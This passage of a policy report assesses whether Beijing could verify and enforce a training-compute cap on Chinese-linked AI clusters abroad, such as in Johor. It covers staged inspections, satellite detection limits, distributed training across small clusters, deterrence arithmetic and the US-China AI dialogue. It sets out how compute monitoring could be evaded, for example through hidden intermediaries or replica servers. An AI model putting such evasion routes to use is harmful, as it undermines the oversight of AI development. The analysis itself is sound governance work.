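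Visits to the data centre would give a better count of the chips, though even an accurate count would not show what the chips were doing. Chinese officials could ask a Chinese owner to walk through its site with a camera while the officials chose which racks to see. Avellar and Grunewald rate such video tours as moderately effective and inspections in person as highly effective, but people can stage either. A 2026 US indictment of three men connected with the server maker Super Micro alleges that non-working replicas with fake serial-number stickers stood in for servers that smugglers had already sent to China.

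### Clusters nobody has declared

China could look for data centres in Malaysia by satellite without asking anyone's permission. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that searchers can find most sites that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for 10,000 H100s, mainly by looking for their cooling equipment. The 10-megawatt figure depends on a single study, in which an image-recognition program found every site above that level but missed all four below it. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if its owner is actively hiding it.

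The 800 H100s that could reach the reporting limit in a year need only about one megawatt of power. Most known Chinese clusters abroad are also in ordinary commercial data centres, so a satellite could find the building without revealing the tenant. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but this is less helpful when the owner rents the chips to another company.

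A developer might also combine several small clusters. In distributed training, each site trains its own copy of the model and exchanges updates with the others only occasionally, instead of after every step. Parshall's simulations suggest that this usually adds little to the computing required, though the exact amount at frontier scale is unknown. If the simulations are right, a developer could split a large run between clusters in Johor and Jakarta more easily than the usual need for fast connections suggests. Partly for this reason, Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, doubt that monitors could safely ignore data centres with only hundreds or a few thousand AI chips.

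### Whether penalties would work in time

Beijing's penalties would hurt any company that does most of its business in China. Officials got the Manus sale reversed, and large companies stopped buying Nvidia chips in China when officials told them to. Losing a permit or a share listing would cost such a company far more than the fines in the investment and data laws.

Deterrence also depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose a company expects to gain $50 million from an unreported run and thinks officials have a 2% chance of discovering it. The penalty would have to exceed $2.5 billion to make the run unprofitable on average. Losing its Chinese business would cost Alibaba more than that, but a small developer may not have that much to lose.

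Officials would find it easier to stop all training at a site than to enforce a cap. They could tell the parent company to end the job, and its engineers could do so from Hangzhou with a few commands. To enforce a cap, officials would have to distinguish a permitted run of 9 × 10²⁶ operations from a forbidden one of 1.1 × 10²⁷, even though both might use the same staff and chips.

Officials would at least have time to respond to a run near the cap, since they could receive several quarterly reports during a year-long run. But a cluster as large as ByteDance's could pass the reporting limit within days, so a useful reporting rule would require companies to declare their plans before they start training. Once training is finished, officials can punish the company, but they can't be sure it has deleted every copy of the weights.

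### The five arrangements compared

The ratings below are for a run slightly above the reporting limit. Under any of these arrangements, officials would be more likely to notice a run near the cap.

| Arrangement | Visibility | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Owned cluster | Medium to high: filings usually identify the site, and the owner can count its chips, but officials still have to ask what they are training | High: officials can order the parent to stop the run or sell the site |
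| Leased cluster | Medium: the tenant has the contract, invoices and logs, but no routine filing shows them to officials | High: the parent can end the run remotely, although the operator keeps the chips |
| Carried data | Low: officials learn of it only if the data needs clearance or the engineers' travel attracts attention | High once they find it: the developer, its staff and the finished model are in China |
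| Intermediary | Low: the lease and power records may name only a local company | Medium: officials can press the Chinese customer, but have little hold over the company with the chips |
| Relocated company | Low: it has no Chinese parent and may have nothing to file in China | Low: officials have leverage only over family, investors or business still in China |

### Whether Beijing would want to enforce the promise

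Beijing has a strong reason not to meter offshore compute strictly, because it helps Chinese companies compete and may supply more than a third of the computing power available to them. A company that had to wait for approval before each large run would lose time to American rivals. MOFCOM's October draft reflects this concern by offering simplified licensing to Chinese companies that run their own computing centres abroad.

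The same draft is evidence that officials worry about dangerous models. According to AsiaOne, MOFCOM said the controls were partly intended to prevent misuse, including by systems that can write and modify malicious software on their own. Beijing also has a reason to measure offshore compute, because it needs to know how badly its companies would suffer if Washington cut off their access. A cap of 10²⁷ might suit China, since American companies have more computing power and would probably reach it first.

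Sharing the reports with other governments would be much less attractive to Beijing, because a truthful list of Chinese clusters abroad would show Washington where to tighten its chip controls. Beijing might prefer to keep the figures to itself, but then its partners would have to take its word that companies were obeying the cap. Koopmanschap and Barten do not discuss how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

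Washington may soon be able to do some of this checking without Beijing's help. Its new licensing rule starts at 750 H100s for Chinese groups, slightly below the 800 that could reach the reporting limit of 10²⁵ operations in a year. The licence files should therefore cover most openly leased clusters that a Chinese company could use to pass the limit in that time. Both governments could still miss clusters that are leased through hidden intermediaries or use non-US chips.

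### What the US-China AI dialogue covers

During Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States in September 2026, the two governments agreed to set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) says the next round of talks was due in November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the White House described the agreement in almost the same terms, but called the technology "super intelligence". Officials had held a first AI dialogue shortly before the visit as part of their regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

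*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the talks to cover how to test advanced models before release and keep humans in charge of the technology. The dialogue contains no commitment to slow AI development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). Neither government's announcement mentions inspections, data centres in third countries or the size of training runs.

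Beijing could still use the incident channel to warn Washington if a Chinese model trained in Johor began breaking into American computers. But an unreported training run that had caused no harm probably wouldn't count as an incident. The two governments have not said publicly who will staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

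When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He also said in the interview that US officials had curtailed China's remote access to advanced chips. Chinese officials who used the dialogue to describe their companies' clusters in Malaysia would therefore be informing a government that is trying to restrict those clusters.
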